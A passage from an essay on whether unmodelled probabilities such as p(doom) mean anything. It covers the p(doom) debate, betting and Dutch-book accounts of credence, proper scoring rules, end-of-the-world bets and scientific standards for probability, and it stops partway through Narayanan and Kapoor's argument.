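# Precise Subjective Probabilities Without Explicit Models in AI Safety Judgements

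## The dispute over numbers in AI safety, and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. People in the field regularly make two kinds of judgement. Some are about the size of a risk, such as "the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%". Others are about how a measure would change that risk, such as "outside testing of AI models lowers the chance". Usually neither kind is based on a written calculation. The speaker has read the arguments and thought them over, and the figure or verdict expresses their overall view. There is no record of past AI catastrophes on this scale, so the probabilities cannot be checked against one in the usual way.

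The best-known of these figures is p(doom), the probability that AI will cause a disaster for humanity. The term spread after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and interviewers, colleagues and strangers now routinely ask people for their number. Answers range from below 0.1% to above 90%. The dispute over this practice involves an old problem in the philosophy of probability about what a number for a one-off event means and what justifies a person in stating one.

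### The terms

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A researcher who thinks an AI takeover (AI systems seizing control from humans) is about as likely as rolling a six on a die gives it a credence of roughly 0.17.

An *explicit model* is a written set of variables, links and numbers from which someone else can recompute a probability or an effect. A toy model with invented figures might put the chance that a company builds, by 2040, an AI system able to seize control at 0.5, the chance that the company then loses control of it at 0.2, and the chance that humans never regain control after that at 0.5. Multiplying these gives a 0.05 chance of a permanent takeover. All three inputs may be guesses, and putting them in a model doesn't make them more accurate, but a critic can change the one he disputes and see how the result changes.

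An *unmodelled probability* is one that a person states from overall judgement, without an explicit model that yields it. *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several considerations and reports that its author's p(doom) had gone from 5% to 1%. A commenter replied that it was not clear why those considerations should add up to that particular drop.

The *sign* of an action's effect is whether the action raises or lowers a risk, and the *magnitude* is by how much. If a law on outside testing cuts the second link in the toy model from 0.2 to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the total falls from 0.05 to 0.025, so the sign is favourable and the magnitude is 2.5 percentage points. "Testing helps" is a claim about sign only, and people often make it with no magnitude in mind.

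An *action-conditional probability* is the probability of an outcome given that someone takes a stated action, for example 0.025 with the testing law and 0.05 without it. A probability given without a stated action is an average of these, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks each action is. A researcher might give a 40% chance that governments will restrict AI, and put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if they do and 30% if they don't. Her overall figure is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.20, or 20%. A colleague who puts the chance at 20% with or without restrictions gives the same overall figure.

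### The quarrel over p(doom)

An early criticism of the term was that it is vague. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, listed some of its meanings: that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it kills us within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the human range of abilities), or that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Each meaning has its own cruxes, the questions whose answers would bring two disagreeing people closer together. A commenter on the piece imagined Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take power from humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts this as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction and says 5%. Alice concludes that Bob expects a good future, but he expects the same future she does and considers it an acceptable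 tradeoff.

Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, raised a related case. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk to include any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. That definition covers a future in which humans keep the Solar System but lose their chance at the billions of galaxies within reach, yet people may call that future "no doom" in conversation. Careful definitions would prevent all of these confusions.

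They would not resolve most of Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaints. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is probably the field's best-known pessimist, and some people had assumed that he more or less invented p(doom). *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which he gives five objections to exchanging p(doom) estimates.

First, he wants probabilities of doom to be conditional on the action taken. A minister who hears "20%" from both of the researchers above learns nothing about whether to restrict AI, although one of them thinks restrictions would cut the risk to a sixth of what it would otherwise be. The same pair illustrates his next point, that people who give the same number may have very different models.

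His remaining objections are about the people who state the numbers. He says their intuitions amount to rough log-odds, and that people may harm their own thinking by forcing those intuitions into numbers. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. On this scale the step from 1% to 10% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%. He says most people also lack elementary training in calibration, which means giving probabilities that match frequencies, so that claims given 20% come true about 20% of the time. And he thinks people use the number much as they use star signs, to classify one another, which puts pressure on their thinking about the underlying questions of fact. King had made a similar complaint, calling the term a shibboleth.

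The thread supports a narrower reading of Yudkowsky's objections than that of one commenter, who took him to oppose credences altogether. He writes that the factual questions ought, at the very end, to sum to a guess about how reality goes, which leaves room for a final number. Another exchange also supports the narrower reading. A commenter traced p(doom) to Yudkowsky's essay *Death with Dignity*, which described success as lying at remote log-odds. Yudkowsky answered that the essay was about fighting for *changes* in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. His position is coherent, since a person can hold that an action improves the odds without claiming to know what the odds are, but he still needs grounds for the sign and magnitude of the change.

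Neel Nanda, who leads research at Google DeepMind on the inner workings of AI models, has more practical objections. He evidently has a p(doom), but he declined to give it when an interviewer asked. He said that he had no great confidence in his answer, and that the custom of asking people for quick figures makes the figures look more important than they are.

Several people in the thread pushed back. One called "What's your P(AI takeover)?" a totally reasonable question and thought it would be crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate when discussing takeover risk. But he conceded a good deal to Yudkowsky, saying he most valued conditional numbers, such as the probability of a bad outcome given certain facts about how misaligned AI systems turn out to be and a certain strategy for reducing the risk. He needed these to decide which kinds of future to work on. Another commenter asked for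 an argument that numbers make thinking harder, given that they obviously add clarity and let a person check several estimates against one another.

The fullest answer to that request compared a credence to an average. Two people at a party tell each other that their average is seven, and assume that they agree. One may have averaged 7, 7 and 7, and the other 1 and 13. Each now wrongly believes that their data match, whereas before the exchange he knew that he knew nothing about the other's data. The comparison works as an argument against exchanging numbers alone, but it is weaker when people also give their reasons. The person who had asked for the argument replied that the remedy was to teach people how numbers mislead.

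### The alternative question

Instead of p(doom), Yudkowsky suggests asking, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" An answer has to name an action and imply some account of why it would work. One commenter replied that if AGI requires scaling several orders of magnitude beyond current models, the minimum sufficient policy is a permanent global halt under a military treaty between China and the United States. If a training run costing less than $50 million can produce AGI, he wrote, possibly no policy is sufficient. His reply shows that his view depends on how large a training run AGI requires, which an answer of "90%" would not have shown.

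Others in the thread thought the question was badly framed. They asked whose policy it meant, whether that of American regulators, the United Nations, or the top people at the top laboratories. They also asked why any single policy should be both necessary and sufficient when a problem may have several adequate solutions. One critic thought the policy was as far removed from a person's model as p(doom) is, so the question was no better for comparing models.

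The objection that bears most on probability concerns the word "prevent". Any policy leaves some chance of extinction, and the question does not specify whether the policy must bring that chance down to 50%, 10% or 1%. A defender thought this pedantic, because someone asked how to fix a door would say it needs a new hinge, without adding that the hinge has a certain probability of fixing it. The critic answered that fixing a door is vastly easier than shaping the future, and imagined someone asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years. I think the critic has the stronger argument, because a policy that one person calls sufficient at a residual risk of 10% may be hopeless to someone who demands 1%. One suggested repair was to require that AI risk be no higher than roughly the background risk of nuclear war, which again relies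 on a number.

### The dispute in 2026

In 2026 the dispute resumed on LessWrong, where critics were by now calling p(doom) a dumb meme. They also argued that the number can obscure a person's evidence. For example, a pessimist by temperament might start out 99% sure of extinction, then learn of a promising safety technique and drop to 90%. That still sounds like bad news, but his odds of extinction have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1, so he judges the technique to be 11:1 evidence that things will go well. A listener who wants to learn from him should ask for that factor, because the 90% mostly reflects his temperament.

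The critics also called the number fatalistic. Some people give a low figure because they expect governments to see the danger and slow down, but a listener may take the low figure as a reason not to slow down. The usual reply is that one person's best and worst efforts change the probability by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point, so the figure conditional on that person's actions is practically the same as the unconditional one. This is right for most private individuals acting alone, but not for a government deciding whether to sign a treaty.

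Liron Shapira, who regularly asks guests on his interview show Doom Debates for their p(doom), granted part of the case. If nearly everyone's figure lay between 10% and 90%, he wrote, arguing over 30% or 70% would waste everyone's time. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or reject the question, and he finds that their policy arguments often follow from their number. His example is Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a November debate on whether to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the ban and gave a p(doom) above 90%. Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued against it and gave one below 0.1%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least about 9,000.

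A gap that wide surely reflects a real disagreement about the world, and it is useful for an interviewer to find it in the first minute. It is harder to tell from one debate whether the policy *follows* from the number. Someone who expects engineers to keep control of superintelligence, as they have of earlier machines, will both give a low number and oppose a ban. That expectation, rather than the number, then explains the opposition.

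*In partial defence of p(doom)* also defends the number, as a way to start a conversation. It gives the example of asking an employee at a frontier AI company for theirs. An answer under 1% suggests that the person doesn't know the arguments, while an answer of 80% means that the two can go straight to discussing what someone in that job should do. The post finds the number not very useful between people who already know the basics. *We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, focuses instead on the assumptions behind the disagreement. It came out of a project for the research programme AI Safety Camp.

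### Three questions that people run together

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: whether a person may state a number at all for an event like this, whether it may be a single exact number, and whether it may determine what to do. The answers are largely independent, so a person might state a number but refuse to let it determine any decision.

People who favour stating a number argue that "probably not" already conveys a probability, only less clearly, since people mean different things by the same words. Opponents hold that a probability needs a frequency or a tested model behind it. King reports that opponents on Twitter dismissed p(doom) as made up, and The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls it a "pseudo-scientific" way to express strength of belief. A third position, more about manners than probability, is that people may have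 a number but should mostly keep it to themselves. One commenter leaves numbers out of his LessWrong posts because about half of the discussion would otherwise be about the number.

People also disagree about how exact a probability should be. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* updates a figure of 3.38% that its author had published just over a year earlier. Defenders of precise credences, which are single exact numbers, argue that a person's choices between bets would reveal such a number whether or not the person could name it. Others prefer a range that is only as precise as the person's calibration supports. A stricter view is that the evidence may not single out one number, however skilled the forecaster.

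People also disagree about how far these numbers should guide action. A commenter on *Don't focus on updating P(doom)* says he would act very differently if his P(doom) were below 20%, because the main bottlenecks would be different. Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, describes how his figure informs his choices. Yudkowsky and several of his critics agree that the useful probabilities are those conditional on particular actions, since an overall 20% is compatible with any ranking of the available measures. The Violet Hour, in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, gives explicit probabilities a smaller role, treating their use as an experiment with certain benefits and not as the correct way to decide. Some would start from the measures and leave the probability aside. One commenter in the Yudkowsky thread recalled an argument about the value of free speech that made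 no progress until he described the mechanisms he would like to see on social media, after which the two quickly agreed on what to do.

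## Probability as betting odds

One common interpretation treats the probability of a one-off event as a betting price rather than a frequency. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, in work of the 1930s, developed this idea independently. On their account, a researcher who gives an AI catastrophe a credence of 0.2 regards 20 cents as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe occurs and nothing if it doesn't. She would buy the ticket for anything less and sell it for anything more. At exactly 20 cents she is indifferent between buying and selling, because by her own credence a buyer has a 0.2 chance of gaining 80 cents and a 0.8 chance of losing 20 cents, so the expected gain is zero.

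The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out de Finetti's version, in which a person buys a ticket for qS that pays a prize S, of any size, if the claim is true. Her betting quotient is q, the price divided by the prize, and de Finetti identified her degree of belief with it. But Ramsey thought cash bets measure belief inexactly, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one and because some people enjoy gambling while others dislike it. He based his theory on preferences among options of every kind.

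By 1929 Ramsey had moved further from the idea that a credence is something in a person's head. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short postscript to the earlier essay, he treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

### The sure-loss argument

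If credences are betting prices, there is a reason for them to obey the laws of probability. Suppose a man's credence in a catastrophe is 0.3 and his credence in no catastrophe is 0.8. A bookmaker sells him a ticket on each outcome, for 30 cents and 80 cents, and the winning ticket pays $1. He has paid $1.10 and will collect $1, so he loses 10 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Credences that add up to less than 1 also expose him to a sure loss. If his were 0.1 and 0.7, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for 80 cents and collect $1.

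Each ticket costs exactly what he thinks it is worth, so neither looks like a bad purchase on its own. The loss appears only when he holds both.

People who think about AI can easily give probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Someone might put the chance of an AI takeover at 10%, the chance of a catastrophe from human misuse of AI at 5%, and the chance of one or the other at 25%, having thought about each on a different day. If the first two exclude each other and each ticket pays $1, a bookmaker can sell this person the "either" ticket for 25 cents and buy the two separate tickets from them for 15 cents in total. They lose 10 cents whatever happens, because they would owe any winnings from the "either" ticket on one of the other two.

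In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, that no finite set of bets at prices that obey the laws of probability guarantees a loss. Without it the argument would be weak, because a person who obeyed the laws might be just as exposed to a guaranteed loss.

Reading all this as a warning about money invites good objections. The man can decline to bet. He may never meet a clever bookmaker, and one who bought both tickets from him at his prices would hand him a sure profit of 10 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek has pointed out that a "Czech Book" argument, built on sure gains, would recommend violating the laws of probability by the same reasoning. Ramsey and de Finetti can answer these objections because both took incoherence, de Finetti's word for credences open to a Dutch book, to be a kind of inconsistency. The two tickets together are worth exactly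 a dollar and the man values them at $1.10, so he has put two prices on the same thing, whether or not anybody trades with him.

A harder objection is that the sensible betting price can differ from the sensible credence even without extinction, inflation or an untrustworthy partner. Suppose a woman must post odds on a long formula that she knows is either a truth of logic or a contradiction, but she can't tell which. The laws of probability give a truth of logic a probability of 1 and a contradiction a probability of 0, so any price in between exposes her to a sure loss. She may therefore do better to post 0 or 1 and hope she is right. But if she has no idea which it is, a credence of about 0.5 surely fits her evidence better.

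### How much coherence leaves open

The debate between Max Tegmark and Dean Ball was roughly a debate between credences in catastrophe of 0.9 for Tegmark and 0.001 for Ball. Each man's credences in catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 1, so no bookmaker could make a certain profit from either man alone. A bookmaker could make one by buying a ticket that pays $1 in a catastrophe from Ball for a tenth of a cent and selling it to Tegmark for 90 cents. That would profit from their disagreement, but it wouldn't help anyone find out which of them was wrong.

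Coherence does constrain how one person's numbers fit together, so an interviewer can check them against each other. The researcher in the first section who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% with government restrictions and 30% without them must give an overall figure between the two. If she answers "35%", she has made a mistake, however likely she thinks restrictions are. She can fix it by lowering the 35% or by raising either of the other figures, and the sure-loss argument gives no reason to prefer one of these changes.

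### Scoring rules

Another way to judge a stated probability is to wait for the outcome and grade the probability with a formula called a scoring rule. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a single yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.2 scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does.

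Squaring the difference makes honesty the best policy. Let q be the forecaster's real credence and p the number she states. By her own lights, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same whatever she says, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. If her real credence is 0.2, she expects a score of 0.16 if she states it, 0.25 if she says 0.5 to sound open-minded, and 0.20 if she says 0 to sound confident.

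Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she actually believes. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if the penalty were the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.2 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 0.2 and only 0.20 for saying 0, so she would do best to exaggerate her confidence.

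De Finetti also used scores of this kind to argue for coherence without a bookmaker. The man who gave 0.3 and 0.8 gets a total Brier score of 1.13 on the two claims if there is a catastrophe and 0.13 if there isn't. Had he said 0.25 and 0.75, he would have scored 1.125 or 0.125, which is better in both cases. For any incoherent set of numbers, there is a coherent set that scores better however things turn out, so the argument also applies to people who refuse to bet.

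But if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compute the Brier penalty of 0.9999 for a forecaster who gave extinction a probability of 0.00005. A forecaster who cares about her score only in futures where someone can read it faces only the penalty of p² for reporting a probability p, so her best policy is to report 0 whatever she believes. The Brier score is therefore no longer proper for extinction, although it still works for nearer events that bear on it, such as whether an AI company will report a serious loss of control by a given date.

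### The case for a number on any question

Neither prices nor scores can determine a probability of AI catastrophe, so people who defend such probabilities need further arguments. Scott Alexander gives several in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

Alexander first argues that percentages express degrees of unlikeliness more clearly than words. Suppose that space agencies hire a team to judge whether people can reach Mars by 2050, and the team studies the evidence, builds no mathematical model, and reports that it is "very unlikely". Nobody would accuse the team of misconduct. But reaching Pluto by 2050 is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. A listener who needs to tell these apart will ask for more and more grades of unlikeliness, which percentages can supply. A space agency might well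 act differently on 5% and on 25%, and "unlikely" covers both. Alexander answers the complaint that percentages suggest precision nobody has by citing studies of forecasters' accuracy, which a later section examines.

This part of the case is strong, and it applies to AI as well as to Mars. Anyone entitled to say "probably not" is also entitled to say "about 10%", provided the listener takes the number as a clearer version of the words. But this doesn't show that the judgement behind either phrase is good.

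Alexander next argues that a probability isn't meant to convey how much the person giving it knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes a stranger has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without revealing which are which. The probability of heads is 50% in each case, though the amount of knowledge differs enormously. The same is true of ordinary words. Asked whether God exists, an eminent philosopher of religion and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds may both say "I'm not sure", and a listener who wants to know how much thought is behind each answer has to ask.

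The coin examples show that the same probability can go with very different amounts of evidence, but not that ignorance always yields a number. In the third case, the 50% comes from the stranger's arbitrary labelling, which makes heads and tails interchangeable for the person guessing. Nobody labelled the outcomes "AI destroys the world" and "AI doesn't" in that way. Alexander nevertheless holds that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. By the same reasoning, someone equally ignorant about three outcomes, such as extinction, survival under AI control and survival under human control, could give extinction one in three. Alexander goes on to argue that nobody is so ignorant. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. Their estimate has to fall somewhere between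 those considerations, and he sees no harm in stating it as a number.

The strongest argument that these numbers are more than a manner of speaking concerns Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. If Samotsvety gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, that number has properties that 38% lacks. Events to which the team gives 17% happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters would give similar numbers, the team would adjust it by sensible amounts as news arrived, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks it is natural to call such a number the chance of the event happening. Someone who objects to calling it a probability may call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

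The argument is convincing for impeachment, but it depends on properties that the 20% figure mostly lacks. The figure can't be checked against a run of similar questions, traders can't test it over the years, and independent experts don't converge on it, as the spread of p(doom) figures shows. Alexander concedes that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but says a probability is still the best way to represent a lightly held opinion. This defends the figure as a report of opinion, which is a weaker defence than the Samotsvety comparison seemed to offer.

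He also rejects the charge that people use probabilities in place of reasoning. In his view, saying that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 20% is the same type of claim as saying "climatologists believe global warming is real". It refers people to someone whose arguments they can read.

In *Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, focuses more on decisions than on language. He examines the habit, common among effective altruists, of using probabilities and expected value to think about real choices, including ones that don't obviously lend themselves to it. His opening example on his blog, Cold Takes, is a travel insurance policy that costs $10 and would refund a $500 airfare. He thinks there is about a 1% chance that he will use it, so the expected refund is $5 and he shouldn't buy it. Ideally, he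 would make every decision this way, which he calls unrealistic but something to approximate. Trying to do so means writing down a probability and a value, which lets a friend object to a specific one.

In the insurance example, only the chance of a claim is uncertain, because the contract fixes the payout at $500. Most choices about AI also involve uncertainty about what an action would do. A government considering a law on testing AI models, for example, doesn't know how much the law would reduce the danger. One reply to Karnofsky took this worry further by imagining a person at a poker table who doesn't know the rules, what is in a deck of cards, or even what a card game is. Such a person would do well to ask questions before putting probabilities on anyone's hand. The disagreement over whether explicit credences are helpful at this stage depends partly on whether people thinking about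 AI are in that position or are playing a familiar game with hidden cards.

### What a forced bet shows

Critics of unmodelled probabilities reply to the betting account that anyone will state odds under enough pressure. If you offer a woman a good sum for her odds that Ukraine's wheat harvest in 2093 will be larger than in 2092, she will say something near 0.5, though she had no such number a minute earlier and has learned nothing about wheat since. Philosophers call this a forced betting situation, in which a person must post odds and an opponent then chooses the size and direction of the bets. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used it in 1976 as a first step towards showing that incoherence is always irrational. A person in that position usually has good reason to keep her odds coherent, but the pressure to state them adds no evidence for them.

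A contributor to *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, an exchange on this dispute, adds that people can't find precise numerical credences by looking inward, and takes this as strong evidence that the mind doesn't automatically calculate them. If that is right, the forced bettor makes up her number on the spot. This is a problem for De Finetti's identification of belief with a betting quotient. It is much less of a problem for Ramsey's 1929 view, which requires only that a person's choices fit together, not that she already have a number in mind.

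The best argument for treating probabilities as betting odds is that people have to bet anyway, whether or not they think about the odds. A traveller who turns down the $10 policy has acted as if the chance of a claim were below 2%, and a government that declines to sign a treaty has also taken one side of a bet. This is a good reason to think about likelihoods before acting. But the traveller's refusal shows only that his probability is below 2%, and he would also have refused if it were 0.1%. To get an exact price from him, someone would have to offer him many policies at different prices and insist on an answer each time. Whether he ought to have an exact price is a separate dispute, and the philosopher Adam Elga's argument about a pair of bets is central to it.

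The critics are right about evidence, and Alexander in effect agrees, since on his view a probability doesn't describe how much anyone knows. A minister who hears "20%" from an adviser should also ask what the adviser has studied and what would change the figure.

### Bets on extinction

Some people treat betting as a test of sincerity. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2016) that he used to think people who bet were fools and now thinks people who don't are knaves. A reader replied that someone who is very confident but also very averse to losing will refuse even attractive odds.

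Betting odds are a poor measure of beliefs about extinction. A ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless to everybody, because no one will be around to cash it. A convinced pessimist and a convinced optimist would both price it at about zero. They would also both pay nearly $1 for a ticket that pays if humanity survives, since the money would be no use to them if humanity died out. Prices of 0 and 1 are coherent, so the sure-loss argument does not rule them out. Read literally, the betting account would imply that nobody believes there is any risk of extinction.

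The standard fix is for the optimist to pay first. Caplan (2017) published the terms of such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if non-aligned AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Caplan also wins if a human deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, though he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

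The probability implied by these terms depends on interest rates. Yudkowsky gets $100 and repays $200, so he breaks even at a 50% chance of doom by 2030 if thirteen years of interest are ignored. Caplan himself called the deal mainly a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates stay below 5.5% a year, because at 5.5% he could have doubled his $100 without Yudkowsky. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since no loan would be repaid if the world ended.

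If r is the real interest rate and n the number of years, the bet matches an ordinary loan when the chance of doom is 1 − (1 + r)ⁿ/2. The bet favours a pessimist who thinks doom is more likely than that, and an optimist who thinks it is less likely. The last column is for a similar four-year bet.

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom, 13 years | Break-even chance of doom, 4 years |
|---|---|---|
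| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | about 0% | 38% |

A 13-year bet on these terms can therefore suit a pessimist whose credence in doom is 40% or one whose credence is 5%, depending on what each would pay for a loan. The shorter bet is more informative, and Caplan has now made a real one. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports that he has paid Greg Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world is still here on 1 January 2030, less than four years after the bet. He has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks they all would if they took their view seriously.

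The bet's price also depends on trust. If Caplan thought there was a 10% chance that a surviving Yudkowsky wouldn't pay, then at 2% interest his break-even chance of doom would fall from 35% to 28%. One commenter thought this risk was hard to separate from the subject of the bet, because someone who believes the world is ending has less reason to protect his credit. Another doubted that both parties, or their estates, would remember to settle in 2030, and thought this affected the bet's value more than the chance of the world ending did.

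Yudkowsky proposed his bet with Caplan half as a joke, to use Caplan's winning streak to help the world survive, and the terms oblige Caplan to mention this. In 2016 Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance", so inferring his credence from its price would ignore his own explanation.

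Colbourn had other kinds of reasons for an earlier bet, in 2024. The other party sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, and Colbourn will owe €20,000 plus inflation if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. Critics told him that a bank loan would be a better deal. He answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, that money for PauseAI in 2024 was worth more to him than nearly twice as much at the end of 2027, and that he wanted to show how serious he was. These are sensible reasons to bet, but they aren't probabilities. Critics also argued that a pessimist who intends to pay his debts must keep the money available, and so loses much of the benefit of having it early.

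One proposal on LessWrong is to bet on protective policies, such as an American moratorium on data centres before 2030, instead of on extinction, so that the winner is alive to collect. A bettor's fair price still doesn't equal their probability, because a pessimist expects money to be more useful in the futures where the policy passes. If he gives the moratorium a 20% chance and thinks a dollar will be worth twice as much to him if it happens, his fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it happens is 33 cents.

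The same complication appears in bets on AI and the economy. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that Karnofsky wins, for $5,000, if AI has dramatically changed the world economy for better or for worse by the end of 2044. Caplan judges whether it plausibly has, so Karnofsky is relying on Caplan's honesty as well as on his own forecast.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a larger wager from August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. At these odds the bet breaks even at a 20% chance of such growth, if a dollar is worth the same to the bettors whether they win or lose. But MacAskill's side collects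 only in a world that has just become much richer. If a dollar is worth half as much to them in that world, the bet is worth taking only if their credence is at least one in three.

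## Probability as the sciences use it

MacAskill's bet with Moll gives outsiders some idea of what each man believes, but nobody would cite it in a scientific paper as the probability of explosive growth. Scientists who publish a probability expect readers who started with different opinions to be able to check it. They usually get the number by counting past cases, running a model that others have tested, or working out how probable the data would be if a hypothesis were true.

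### Counting cases

An insurer who gives a driver a 4% chance of an accident this year has counted accidents among similar drivers. Those drivers are the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability for a new case. If 4,000 of 100,000 similar drivers had an accident last year, the frequency is 4%, and anyone with the records can repeat the count.

Choosing the class takes judgement. The same driver may be 22 years old, own a sports car and have a clean record, and each fact puts him in a class with a different frequency. People in narrower classes resemble him more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the class of people exactly like him has one member. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and no general rule solves it. But an insurer can publish its choice, so a driver who thinks he is in the wrong class can propose a better one. He couldn't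 do that if the insurer had only a feeling about him.

### Running a tested model

Weather forecasters use a physical model of the atmosphere. Because they don't know the exact present state of the air, they run the model perhaps fifty times from slightly different starting conditions. If rain falls on a town in 15 of the runs, the model's probability of rain there is 30%. A single dry day can't show that this number was wrong, but forecasters publish these numbers daily, so a critic can collect a thousand days with a 30% forecast and check whether it rained on about 300 of them.

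Reactor meltdowns are too rare for nuclear engineers to check their estimates this way, so they draw fault trees. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose that a reactor overheats in an emergency only if both of its cooling pumps fail, and that each pump fails 1 time in 100, according to operating records. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000. But a critic may notice that the pumps are in the same basement, and that a flood disables both of them in 1 emergency in 1,000. Adding the flood raises the chance of overheating to about 11 in 10,000.

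The critic found the mistake without waiting for an accident, because the engineers had written down the assumption of independence. A fault tree still leaves out any failure that the people who draw it haven't thought of.

### Asking how probable the data are

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses. The chance of exactly nine heads is about 1% for a fair coin and about 27% for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The tosses therefore favour the biased coin over the fair one by a factor of about 27.

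Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, based his significance tests on the probability of the data given a hypothesis. Bayesian statistics instead calculates the probability of the hypothesis given the data, as Weirich (2015) explains in *The Subjective Statistician*. That requires a *prior*, the credence a person had in the hypothesis before seeing the data. Someone whose prior was 1% for the biased coin and 99% for a fair one should now give the biased coin 22%. Someone who began at 50% should now give it 96%. They still disagree about the coin, but they can agree on the factor of 27, which a third person can recompute.

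A successful prediction supports a theory more strongly when the result was unexpected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, when observers on Arthur Eddington's two expeditions found an effect that Einstein had predicted. Because physicists had not expected the result, they should have raised their credence in his theory more than an expected result would have warranted.

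The pessimist in the first section, who took a safety technique as 11:1 evidence that things will go well, was reporting a factor of this kind. But nobody else can recompute his 11, because that would require a hypothesis about dangerous AI precise enough to give a probability that the technique would succeed, and a rival hypothesis that gave a different probability.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

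The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no probability of extinction from AI meets standards like these. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is that a government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to them, and shouldn't base it on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who predicts the odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because people can ignore the odds. Their example of a restriction is a limit on releasing open AI models, which would disadvantage the people and companies that stand to benefit from such models. If the government justifies the limit with a probability, the forecaster has to explain that probability. Narayanan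 and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic activity, and they think companies may find them helpful.

They then argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by appealing to past cases, a theory, or trust in the forecaster's own judgement.

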